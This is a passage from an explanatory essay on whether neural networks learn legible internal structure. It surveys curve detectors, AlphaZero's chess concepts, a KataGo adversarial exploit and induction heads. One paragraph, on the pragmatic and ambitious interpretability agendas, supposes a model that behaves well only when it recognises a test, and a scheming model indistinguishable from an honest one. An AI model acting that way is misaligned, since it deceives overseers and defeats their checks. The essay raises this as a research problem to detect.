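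*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changed two things at once, because shared neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore uses a global measure that ignores exact distances. It joins all the items with the shortest possible set of links and checks whether two models link the same pairs. This agreement also tended to rise with the models' capacity, and it weakened when the lengths of the links had to match too. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a set always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In that paper's tests, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of those that two models shared, so the global measure adds rather little to the local one.

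The size of the collection matters even more. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, agreement between vision and language stayed stable. They infer that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

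Richer descriptions only partly closed this gap. The improvement stopped at captions of 100 to 250 words. At that length, vision and language models' agreement on the overall ordering of similarities was only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between two vision models. When Koepke and colleagues ranked recent language models by reasoning and general knowledge, the rising trend did not continue. It partly continued when they ranked them by text prediction and common sense.

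Shi and colleagues agree that the overlap falls in larger collections, but attribute at least part of the fall to the test. An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a collection of 15 million than in one of 1,024, so the models' representations have to match in finer detail to produce the same overlap. Shi and colleagues also found that correcting for chance can create a trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA with vision models from 0.68 to −0.85, but it did not change the sign when they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones. That family had only three sizes, so neither number is strong evidence. In another family, scaling the activations differently reversed the trend even at a fixed layer. Shi and colleagues therefore consider global convergence an open question.

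The choice of examples also matters. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) shows that researchers can raise or lower the agreement between vision and language models by selecting images on which vision models agree more or less with one another. Koepke and colleagues cite 2025 work in which agreement depended on how much information the two kinds of data shared, and in which models of three-dimensional shapes matched other models less well.

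Models trained on similar data share a good deal of structure, and vision and language models share at least a coarse map of the world. This moderately supports the shared-structure view, but it doesn't establish that networks compute in the same way, because all these tests compare how models represent items, not how they compute those representations. It also isn't direct evidence that networks are legible.

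### Legible parts in very large numbers

Beckmann and Queloz take the evidence for orderly mechanisms seriously but don't expect networks to consist of nothing else, which makes their work a good starting point for the long-inventory view. They distinguish three levels at which a language model might be said to understand something. It may have a feature for a thing or property, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It may connect features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. Or it may have a compact circuit that replaces many memorised facts with the principle behind them.

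Beckmann and Queloz also cite evidence that models memorise passages word for word, store statistics on which words follow which, and use heuristics based on shallow correlations. These cruder mechanisms don't disappear when better ones form, and a model may use several at once. So even when researchers find a neat circuit for a task, the model may have produced a particular answer some other way. Similarly, a student who understands multiplication may still answer 7 × 8 from memory, and an account of how the student multiplies would not explain that answer.

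The number of parts is a separate problem. The researchers who found the bridge feature also found millions of others in the same model, including one for transport infrastructure that responded to ferries, tunnels and wormholes. At one minute each, checking a million features would take a person more than eight years of full-time work. A million features also form about 500 billion pairs, and the two features in any pair might interact. Most pairs probably don't matter, and software can do much of the checking, but someone still has to find the pairs that matter.

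Exceptions also add up across steps. Suppose a model needs ten steps to reach an answer, and a legible account predicts each step correctly 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the account gets all ten steps right only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). An inventory of good descriptions can therefore be unreliable as a whole. The quantization model treats a network's abilities as a long series of separate skills, learned roughly in order of how often they are useful. It similarly suggests that a network has a few widely used mechanisms and a great many rare ones.

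Researchers disagree about what to do if this is right. In December 2025 Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explained that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely because progress, both their own and other groups', had disappointed them. They now prefer to start from a concrete safety problem, pick a task on which they can measure success, and try simple methods first. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Without a full inventory of the model's features, they could look for one direction that tracks whether the model treats a situation as a test, suppress it, and see whether the behaviour changes.

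Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal of complete understanding the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that a model's behaviour may not show which of two explanations is right, for instance when a scheming model acts exactly like one that isn't scheming. He also argued that knowledge of mechanisms is more likely to carry over to future systems. He thinks researchers can measure progress by disabling everything outside a proposed circuit and seeing how small the circuit can get while still doing its task. His group had trained small language models with most weights held at zero, which made the circuits smaller and easier to read, though such models need much more computation than ordinary ones to reach the same performance.

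Barez and colleagues list the pragmatic and ambitious programmes among six orientations in the field. Both assume that at least some parts of a network can be understood, but they differ over whether understanding the rest can wait. If the risks lie in edge cases, as Hendrycks and Hiscott argue, waiting is dangerous, which favours Gao's goal. But the same edge cases would mean that goal takes a great deal of work to reach. The disappointing results of Nanda's team show that complete descriptions are hard to produce with current methods, though such descriptions may still exist. Gao's results come from small networks built to be easier to read. We can't tell from either set of results how long a complete account of an ordinary large model would be.

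### Laws of training instead of an inventory

The way a network trains may have a short description even if the network's contents do not. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory of training is starting to emerge, and propose to call it learning mechanics. It would describe training as mechanics describes moving objects, with the weights in place of an object's position and the slope of the loss in place of a force. Simon and colleagues see complexity as the main obstacle, since researchers can observe every step of training.

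Some of their evidence comes from simplified cases. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies and adds, and researchers can describe how it learns with fairly simple mathematics. Other evidence comes from regularities in full-sized networks. Scaling laws, for example, relate a model's loss to its size by a formula such as

loss = *a* × *N*⁻ᵇ,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If *b* were 0.1, a model ten times larger would have a loss about 21 per cent lower, because 10⁻⁰·¹ ≈ 0.79. The formula is short, legible and easy to test, and it contains no information about what the larger model knows.

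Simon and colleagues accept this limit. They want to predict overall statistics, and note that a map as detailed as the world would be as large as the world and of little use. They compare their theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect each to help the other. Physics applies to every animal but doesn't explain what a liver does. A successful learning mechanics could similarly explain why networks favour certain kinds of solution without revealing what a particular network had learned. They also prioritise accurate predictions of the average case over guarantees about the worst case, so the theory might be of little help with rare inputs.

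Their programme is compatible with both views of a network's contents. Its search for representations that recur across models is the part most relevant to the dispute. An explanation of why these representations recur would strengthen the shared-structure view, and could help researchers know in advance which features to look for.

### Where the views part

One legible circuit can refute the claim that no part of a network makes sense, but it can't distinguish the shared-structure view from the long-inventory view, since both predict legible circuits. To tell those apart, researchers also need to know how often mechanisms recur, how much of a task they cover, and how many more a larger network needs. The views give different answers to six questions:

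| Question | Parts are untidy | Scale favours shared structure | Parts are tidy, the whole is long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do networks develop concepts that people recognise but did not build in? | Rarely | Often | Often, among a great many others |
| Does the same mechanism form in separately trained networks and serve many tasks? | Seldom | Yes, and more so with scale | Sometimes, alongside many special-purpose ones |
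| Does a network keep a simple internal record of the situation it is predicting? | No, only a tangle of cues | Yes, and it uses the record | Yes, but it also uses shortcuts |
| If a task has a short, exact method, does training find it? | Usually not | Usually, given enough training | In part, mixed with heuristics |
| When a part looks meaningless, where does the mess lie? | In the network | In the units researchers chose | Partly in each |
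| How does a faithful description grow as networks do? | About as fast as the network | Much more slowly | With the number of facts and exceptions the network has learned |

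## What vision, chess, Go and speech networks learned

Sutton's examples are a good place to look for concepts that people recognise but did not build in. If the inference from his essay is right, the human knowledge that developers left out of the design should also be largely missing from the trained networks' computations.

### Edges and curves in vision networks

Computer vision researchers no longer program the search for edges, which Sutton says the field has discarded, but trained networks still learn to detect edges. According to *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, it is widely accepted that the first layer of a network trained on natural images learns filters that respond to edges at particular angles.

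Researchers disagree more about what the later layers learn. The best-studied case is a family of curve detectors in InceptionV1, a network trained to sort photographs into categories such as dog breeds. Although none of the categories is "curve", ten neurons in one early layer, 3b, respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron prefers curves at a different orientation, and together they cover most of the circle. *Zoom In* traces how these neurons combine the outputs of simpler ones in earlier layers.

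The earliest of these layers detect edges and lines, and the next ones combine them into small, crude curve detectors. By layer 3a, just before 3b, the curve detectors are fairly good, but each also responds weakly to curves that face the opposite way. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects a 3a neuron to a 3b neuron, with one weight for each nearby position in the image. When both neurons detect curves of the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid trace out the curve itself. The 3b neuron therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve, each in the right place and at the right angle. The weights from 3a detectors for the opposite orientation are negative.

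The negative weights would explain why the 3b neurons no longer respond to curves facing the wrong way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 3b neuron reads five positions, with a weight of 1 for the matching 3a detector and −1 for the opposite one. Each 3a detector has an activation of 1 for its own curve and 0.3 for the reverse. The total for a curve facing the right way is

5 × 1 − 5 × 0.3 = 3.5.

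For a curve facing the wrong way, the neuron's weighted sum is 5 × 0.3 − 5 × 1 = −3.5, which the network replaces with zero. Without the negative weights, the neuron's activation would be 1.5. The pattern of weights rotates with the neuron's preferred orientation, so one rule describes the whole family of neurons.

A neuron that responds to curves could be detecting something else that tends to be curved. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of the ten neurons show clocks. Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, therefore drew plain curves and found that some of them raised that neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how the neuron had responded to them. The images that activated it most strongly were reliably curves. But across all levels of activation,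 weighted by how much each adds to the neuron's average output, clear and imperfect curves made up only 55 per cent. The researchers attributed the rest to noise and to faint curves that a person misses, which is plausible but leaves the description less certain for weak activations. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could also change the activation by several standard deviations. "It detects curves" is a good summary of the neuron, but it wouldn't predict those changes.

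### Writing curve detectors by hand

If researchers understand a circuit, they should be able to build it without training. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tried this with InceptionV1's curve detectors. They wrote a small program that set the weights of a new network, with hundreds of neurons over five layers, using the main ideas they had read from the trained weights. They then showed both networks drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, and the hand-made curve neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did.

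This is a small version of Lillicrap and Kording's test, in which people use their description of a network to write an image classifier directly. The description of the curve circuit passes this smaller test for one family of neurons near the input, which is strong evidence that some part of a trained network can have a short and faithful description. However, the match was approximate, and *Zoom In* mentions many smaller weights in the original circuit whose role the researchers did not understand.

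The team understood the basics of the curve family at first glance. They expected to spend a week on it but spent months, and they came to think that a complete investigation of ten neurons would fill a book. This fits the long-inventory view rather well, since the main idea was easy to find but the full account kept growing.

Some other features in InceptionV1 are less familiar. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, a pattern that often occurs where an object in focus meets a blurred background. The researchers had not expected these neurons and were confused by them at first, but the description is short and easy to follow. So a network can learn a concept that people can understand but had no name for.

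Deeper in the network, separate sets of neurons detect dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. Each set inhibits the other, and a later layer combines them into neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had found this, because the network could have relied on a jumble of eyes, fur and snout. When the researchers deleted a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right, which shows that it uses the detector. InceptionV1 also has neurons that respond to unrelated things, including one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

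Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in three other vision networks, but called this evidence anecdotal. All four networks use convolution, which might explain some of the resemblance. Vision transformers are a better test because they have less built-in knowledge about images. They divide an image into patches and use attention to combine them. Kim, Kim and colleagues studied three vision transformers in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025). They separated overlapping features using sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to represent activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the second layer of one transformer, they found curve detectors, each responding most strongly to a particular angle, that together covered all angles.

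Researchers have also applied the same method to InceptionV1 itself, where the ten curve neurons leave gaps between their preferred orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports more curve detectors that fill some of these gaps. Researchers had missed them by looking at one neuron at a time.

Kim and colleagues labelled about 6,600 features by hand and found that those in the early and late layers were generally easier to interpret than those in the middle. Some middle-layer features tracked things like the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. People could describe these features, but only with considerable effort.

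### Phonetic structure in speech models

Speech recognition has a similar history. The losing entrants in the 1970s competition had drawn on phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish "bat" from "pat". Modern self-supervised models such as wav2vec 2.0 learn from recordings without transcripts, by identifying hidden stretches of audio from the sound around them, so nobody tells them which phonemes exist. In *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (2021), Pasad, Chou and Livescu compared the activations in each layer of wav2vec 2.0 with known properties of the speech. Acoustic detail was most prominent in the early layers, followed by phonetic information and then information about words. The last layers became more like the input again. Choi, Pasad and colleagues reported in 2024 that several models of this kind represent words that sound alike as more similar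 than synonyms. Both studies measure what information is present, not how the models use it. Still, general methods trained on sound do seem to learn about phonemes, even though building in that knowledge had been a handicap.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Photographs and recordings of speech come from people, and people chose the categories that InceptionV1 had to learn. Vision and speech networks may contain human concepts only because their training data did. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) sought to avoid this problem by studying a network that learned chess without seeing a human game. With search, AlphaZero plays better than any person.

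AlphaZero consists of a search program and a network that takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. McGrath and colleagues studied only the network, which has 20 main layers with 16,384 activations each. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. For example, one simple concept is 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took more complicated concepts, such as king safety and piece mobility, from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose developers had written formulas for them by hand. They also wrote 116 concepts of their own, including forks and pins.

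The researchers drew positions from 100,000 human games and trained linear probes to predict each concept from the activations in one layer. They penalised large weights so that each probe relied on only a small fraction of the activations. They tested the probes for concepts with a continuous range of values on 30,000 new positions.

The position on the board determines the value of every concept, so a sufficiently powerful probe could calculate all of them without using AlphaZero's calculations. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so if it succeeds on a complicated concept, the network has probably done most of the calculation already. As a check, McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw board and trained others to predict random numbers.

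They scored the probes for continuous concepts by

*r*² = 1 − (squared error of the probe ÷ squared error of always guessing the average),

so a perfect probe scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, *r*² rose above 0.75 by the tenth layer after 64,000 steps of training. The probe's typical error was therefore less than half of what it would have been from guessing the average. Early in training the score was very low. It began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at around 128,000, out of a million in total. The researchers trained a second AlphaZero from scratch, and the concepts developed in much the same way, which gives some support to the shared-structure view.

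In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for this threat because its search plays out such exchanges before applying the formula, while AlphaZero's network has to account for it directly. The errors therefore seem to reflect a real difference between the two programs, which people can describe in ordinary chess terms.

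Other concepts were hard to read from AlphaZero's activations. Probes did poorly at counting the pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, and for a few concepts they failed almost completely. This may be partly because a probe that relies on few activations will struggle with information spread over the whole board. Some concepts, such as the difference in piece counts, were easiest to read in an early layer and harder in later ones. The network may use them as intermediate results and then discard them, or later layers may encode them in a form that a linear probe can't read.

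McGrath and colleagues note that their probes show correlation, not causation. A probe for "White can capture the queen" might respond to something else that usually accompanies this. They also explain why it would be difficult to test causation by intervening. If the queen is pinned, shielding its own king from attack, moving it out of danger puts the king in check and changes several other concepts too. Changing the activations directly avoids this but may put the network into a state it never reaches in play, with incoherent results. Human chess concepts are present in AlphaZero to a surprising extent, but the study does not show how much they contribute to its choice of move.

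### Looking ahead without search

Later work on another chess network did test whether the network uses what it represents. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and its network is a transformer that processes each square of the board as a language model processes a token. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied this network without its search program to find out whether it looks ahead to future moves or relies only on heuristics about what good positions look like.

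Jenner and colleagues selected tactical puzzles in which one line of play is clearly best and the first move is hard to judge without considering later ones. For example, a player might need to give up a knight so that a rook can then deliver checkmate on a distant square. If the network relied only on the general look of the position, that square should matter no more than many others. The researchers patched in activations from a different position, one square at a time, and measured the effect on the network's output. The squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect. The researchers also found attention heads that move information between the squares of later moves and those of earlier ones. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

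The patching and the probe are good evidence that the network uses information about future moves. Learning seems to have produced a limited form of look-ahead that nobody programmed, although Sutton treats search and learning as separate general methods. Jenner and colleagues present their result as an existence proof because they chose positions where look-ahead was especially likely.

Follow-up studies in 2025 found more look-ahead and more exceptions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar mechanisms at each step, and that it considers several lines of play. How it does this varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles where the network computes the solution partway through its calculation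 but outputs a different move. It repeats the tests by Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles and concludes that the network still looks ahead, but learned preferences for certain moves override the result. "Leela looks ahead" is therefore a short, easily understood description supported by evidence, but someone who relied on it would mispredict the network's move in these puzzles.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

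Testing for a list of human concepts can't reveal what else AlphaZero has learned. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) tried to find some of this extra knowledge and teach it to people. The paper extracted candidate concepts from AlphaZero's activations without starting from human labels, using complex positions selected with the help of AlphaZero's training history. It then filtered the candidates for informativeness, by testing whether another AI agent could learn them, and for novelty, by comparing the patterns in AlphaZero's games with those in human games.

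Four of the world's top grandmasters took part. They first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions illustrating the same concepts. All four did better in the final round. With so few players, some of the improvement could have come from practice or from a lucky choice of positions. Still, the experiment suggests that experts can learn at least some concepts that a network developed on its own, so people aren't limited to understanding networks through the concepts they already have.

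The researchers kept only concepts that another agent could learn, which removed many of those that people would have been least likely to grasp. The grandmasters' success therefore doesn't tell us what share of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable. They also learned from examples, so they may have got better at choosing moves without being able to state the concepts, which a simple description would have to do.

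### A blind spot in superhuman Go

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it, and judging which groups are alive is one of the first things a beginner learns. KataGo, an open-source program that learned mainly by self-play, is far stronger than any human player, so one would expect it to identify which groups are alive.

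In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it plays ordinary Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. Its most effective strategy is to let KataGo surround a small group of the program's stones, and then to surround the ring of KataGo's stones. KataGo usually fails to defend the ring until it is too late, as though it evaluated those stones as safe. Human experts learned the strategy and used it without a computer's help to beat KataGo and other superhuman programs.

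Whatever KataGo computes to judge a group matches the human concept of life in ordinary games, but not when the stones form a ring. A probe trained and tested only on ordinary games could score very well without revealing the mismatch. Hendrycks and Hiscott warn about this kind of edge case.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three ways to repair the flaw. They trained KataGo on positions constructed to show the attack, alternated many rounds of attack and retraining, and replaced its convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but new adversaries beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring strategy.

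Connected stones live or die together, whatever shape they form. That rule is simple to state, but the networks had not learned to follow it reliably, even after training on many examples of the exact situation in which they went wrong. This is the best evidence from Sutton's cases for the view that general methods produce untidy solutions. But we can't tell from lost games alone whether KataGo has learned many special cases or a fairly simple rule that is wrong about rings. To find out, researchers would have to intervene inside the network while it evaluates a ring.

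## Induction heads: a reusable mechanism nobody designed

When a text repeats itself, a language model can use the first occurrence to predict the second. Researchers have traced this ability in small transformers to pairs of attention heads that follow a rule short enough to state in one sentence. The transformer's designers gave it attention heads but did not program any of them to follow this rule.

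### How two heads copy a pattern

Suppose a text begins "Mrs Dursley saw Mrs", and that each word is one token. Going by the pattern so far, the next word should be "Dursley". In general, the text has the form A B … A, and the rule is to predict B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers apply it:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. This leaves a mark on "Dursley" that amounts to "comes after Mrs".
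2. In a later layer, an induction head compares the current token, the second "Mrs", with the marks at all the earlier positions. The best match is at "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" from there to the current position, which makes the model more likely to output it next.

| Position | Token | Mark left by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | none |
| 2 | Dursley | after "Mrs" |
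| 3 | saw | after "Dursley" |
| 4 | Mrs | after "saw" |

This takes two layers because a head chooses where to read by comparing the contents of positions, and in the first layer each position contains only its own token. A first-layer head could find the first "Mrs", but copying from that position would only give "Mrs" again. Nothing at "Dursley" yet shows which token came before it.

Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. A head compares the current position with a set of numbers at each earlier position, called its key. They let each head blend neighbouring keys:

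new key at position *j* = *s* × key at *j* + (1 − *s*) × key at *j* − 1,

where training chooses a value of *s* between 0 and 1. The blend does the previous-token head's job within a single layer. With this change, one-layer models became much better at using earlier text, which ordinary one-layer models never do, and deeper models improved earlier in training than usual.

The rule also works on pairs that never occurred in training, because the comparison depends only on whether two tokens match. The small models in the study had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, which can form about 4.3 billion ordered pairs. A memorised table would need an entry for each pair, and training could fill in only the entries for pairs that appeared in the training text.

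Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads using random text, where knowledge of English doesn't help. They give the model a sequence of random tokens twice and check whether, during the repeat, a head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes the model more likely to predict it. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the strongest induction heads in eight small open models scored between 0.87 and 0.98 on a test of this attention pattern, where a random head would score about 0.01.

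### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues wanted to know how much of in-context learning these heads explain. In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text to improve its predictions without changing its weights. They measured it as the drop in loss from the 50th token of a text to the 500th, and tracked it through the training of 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

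In models with more than one layer, the difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, since e⁰·⁴ ≈ 1.5. Induction heads formed in the same short period, 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training for the large models. The change caused a visible bump in the overall loss. One-layer models did not form induction heads, and their loss had no such bump.

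The models' predictions also changed as the rule would suggest. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, they became better at completing "The Dursleys". They became worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously come before "Dursley". The rule is a more convincing explanation because it accounts for this new mistake as well as the improvement.

The strongest evidence comes from more than 50,000 tests in which the researchers deleted an attention head. In small models built only from attention layers, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. Most transformers also have layers of ordinary neurons, called MLP layers, which interact with the heads and make deletions harder to interpret. The researchers had no deletion tests for their full-scale models. They graded their evidence accordingly:

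| Claim about in-context learning | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They also suggest another explanation for the timing. The abrupt change might happen when a network first learns to combine heads across layers. Many mechanisms could then form at once, and induction heads might simply be the ones researchers know how to recognise.

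In the 13-billion-parameter model, some induction heads did more than literal copying. As the model processed a sentence in French or German, one head attended to the English word whose translation should come next. Another head helped with a list in which each line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number for that category of pair. This head directed about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the correct category. Both heads seem to apply the rule to things that are alike in meaning. But they are selected examples, and Olsson and colleagues could not work out their mechanism in detail.

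### Function-vector heads in larger models

In-context learning more often means few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should answer "Cairo". Literal copying can't produce this answer, because "Cairo" is not in the prompt.

Function-vector heads, which carry information about which task the examples illustrate, seem to matter more here. To find them, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms. They then shuffle the answers in a new prompt so that its examples no longer demonstrate the task, and replace the head's output with the average. If the correct answer becomes more likely, the head's output contains information about the task.

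Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by function-vector score, and found no overlap in seven models and 5 to 15 per cent overlap in the other five. However, function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than at least 90 per cent of all heads. Deleting a model's induction heads may therefore also remove some function-vector heads.

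To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt deleted induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this lowered few-shot accuracy only about as much as deleting random heads did. Deleting function-vector heads but keeping the top induction heads lowered accuracy substantially. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads on the loss measure that Olsson and colleagues used, in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. The two studies measured different abilities under the same name, so they conflict much less than they seem to. Induction heads formed in all 12 models, which supports the shared-structure view, but their importance for few-shot learning changed with scale. That change weakens the case for extrapolating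 from small models, and Yin and Steinhardt count it against strong versions of universality.

Large models of similar size may rely on induction heads to different extents, depending on how they got their depth. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, studied models of up to 3 billion parameters. Some had grown from shallower networks by duplicating layers, and others ran the same layers several times. Deleting induction heads harmed few-shot learning more in these models than in an ordinary model of the same depth.

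### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Many words consist of several tokens. The word "waxwing", for example, may consist of "w", "ax" and "wing", and the heads described so far would copy it one token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads that copy whole words. They call these concept induction heads, and the familiar kind token induction heads.

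The researchers made prompts in which a passage ending in such a word appears twice. They recorded each head's output just before the word's second appearance and patched it into a prompt whose first passage was different. Some heads then made the word's second token, "ax", more likely, which suggests they carried the whole word, not just its first token. These heads tend to attend to the end of the word that comes next, where models usually gather its meaning.

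When researchers deleted the token induction heads from the language model Llama-2-7b, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate words. Deleting its concept induction heads instead made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. It could copy ordinary English words in either case. With only 32 token induction heads deleted, it paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat. A related model, Llama-3-8b, rewrote a short piece of Python code in a different form with the same meaning.

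Concept induction heads also seem to represent words independently of language. Feucht and colleagues took the heads' outputs while the model was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and patched them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". When they instead patched function-vector heads between translation prompts, the model produced the same word in a different language. So concept induction heads largely determine which word the model outputs, while function-vector heads largely determine its language.

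This division of labour is impressively easy to understand, but it isn't perfectly clear-cut. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also had the highest function-vector score. Deleting token induction heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9b, another of the four models in the study.

### What training data has to do with it

Induction heads reflect the repetitiveness of ordinary text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, report that the heads' formation depends strongly on how often pairs of neighbouring tokens recur and how reliably the first token predicts the second. They could predict when the heads would form from the length of text a model reads at once and the number of texts it processes between updates to its weights, regardless of the model's size.

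*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) summarises earlier experiments that also link in-context learning to bursty data, in which an item appears several times close together and rarely elsewhere. An example is the name of a character in a novel. Copying the name from the previous page often helps, while storing it in the weights would seldom help with other texts.

Kapl and colleagues showed this trade-off with images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight labelled images and one more for the network to label. When every character kept the same label throughout training, the networks first learned to read the label from the examples, then gradually lost that ability as they memorised the labels. When the labels changed from sequence to sequence, memorising them did not help, and all the networks eventually learned to read the labels from the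 examples almost perfectly.

Induction heads form because text repeats itself, which partly supports Hasson and colleagues' view that such rules belong to the data. But unlike their sine network, an induction head also works far outside its training data, on random sequences that don't resemble normal text, so in this case training on many examples has produced a general rule.

The most direct way to test the role of data is to stop rewarding a model for copying. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models, each with a billion parameters, on the same text. For one of them, they ignored the loss on every token that completed a pair already seen in the same context. This excluded 31.7 per cent of the tokens, and the model developed fewer and weaker induction heads. After 5,000 training steps, it continued a repeated random sequence correctly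 only 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model. A third model, with the loss ignored on the same number of randomly chosen tokens, scored 93.5 per cent, so learning from fewer tokens doesn't explain the difference.

The model with less copying still learned tasks from examples. On 34 tasks that require a new answer, such as naming a country's capital, its average accuracy was 19.5 per cent, against 20.6 for the ordinary model. When Şahin and colleagues removed cases where the correct answer happened to appear among the examples and could be copied, the model with less copying did better, scoring 22.1 per cent against 15.1.

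This bears on how function-vector heads develop. In the models that Yin and Steinhardt followed through training, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that copying is a stepping stone to the more abstract mechanism. However, function-vector heads still formed in the model with less copying, so they can't need much of it to develop. That model kept some ability to copy, so a weak version of the conjecture could still be true. The main comparison used only one training run of each kind, though a larger pair of models showed similar trends.

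### How tidy the description is

Induction heads easily pass the legibility test, since a person can work through their rule on a four-word text. In some small models, Olsson and colleagues could find the heads by reading the weights, much as a programmer recognises an algorithm in source code.

Although the rule is short, the list of parts that carry it out may be long. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, who removed a model's heads one after another, starting with those that copied least. The model's total capacity for copying fell almost steadily from the start, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute a little. If only a few heads did the copying, the early removals should have made little difference. Such redundancy can also mislead researchers who delete one head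 at a time, because if either of two heads can do a job alone, deleting just one changes nothing and both look unimportant.

The description matches a network's behaviour on repeated text better than it matches the steps inside the network. In GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different mechanism, in which one head finds the earlier copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. This mechanism would give the same outputs, but the account with marks would be wrong about how the model produced them.

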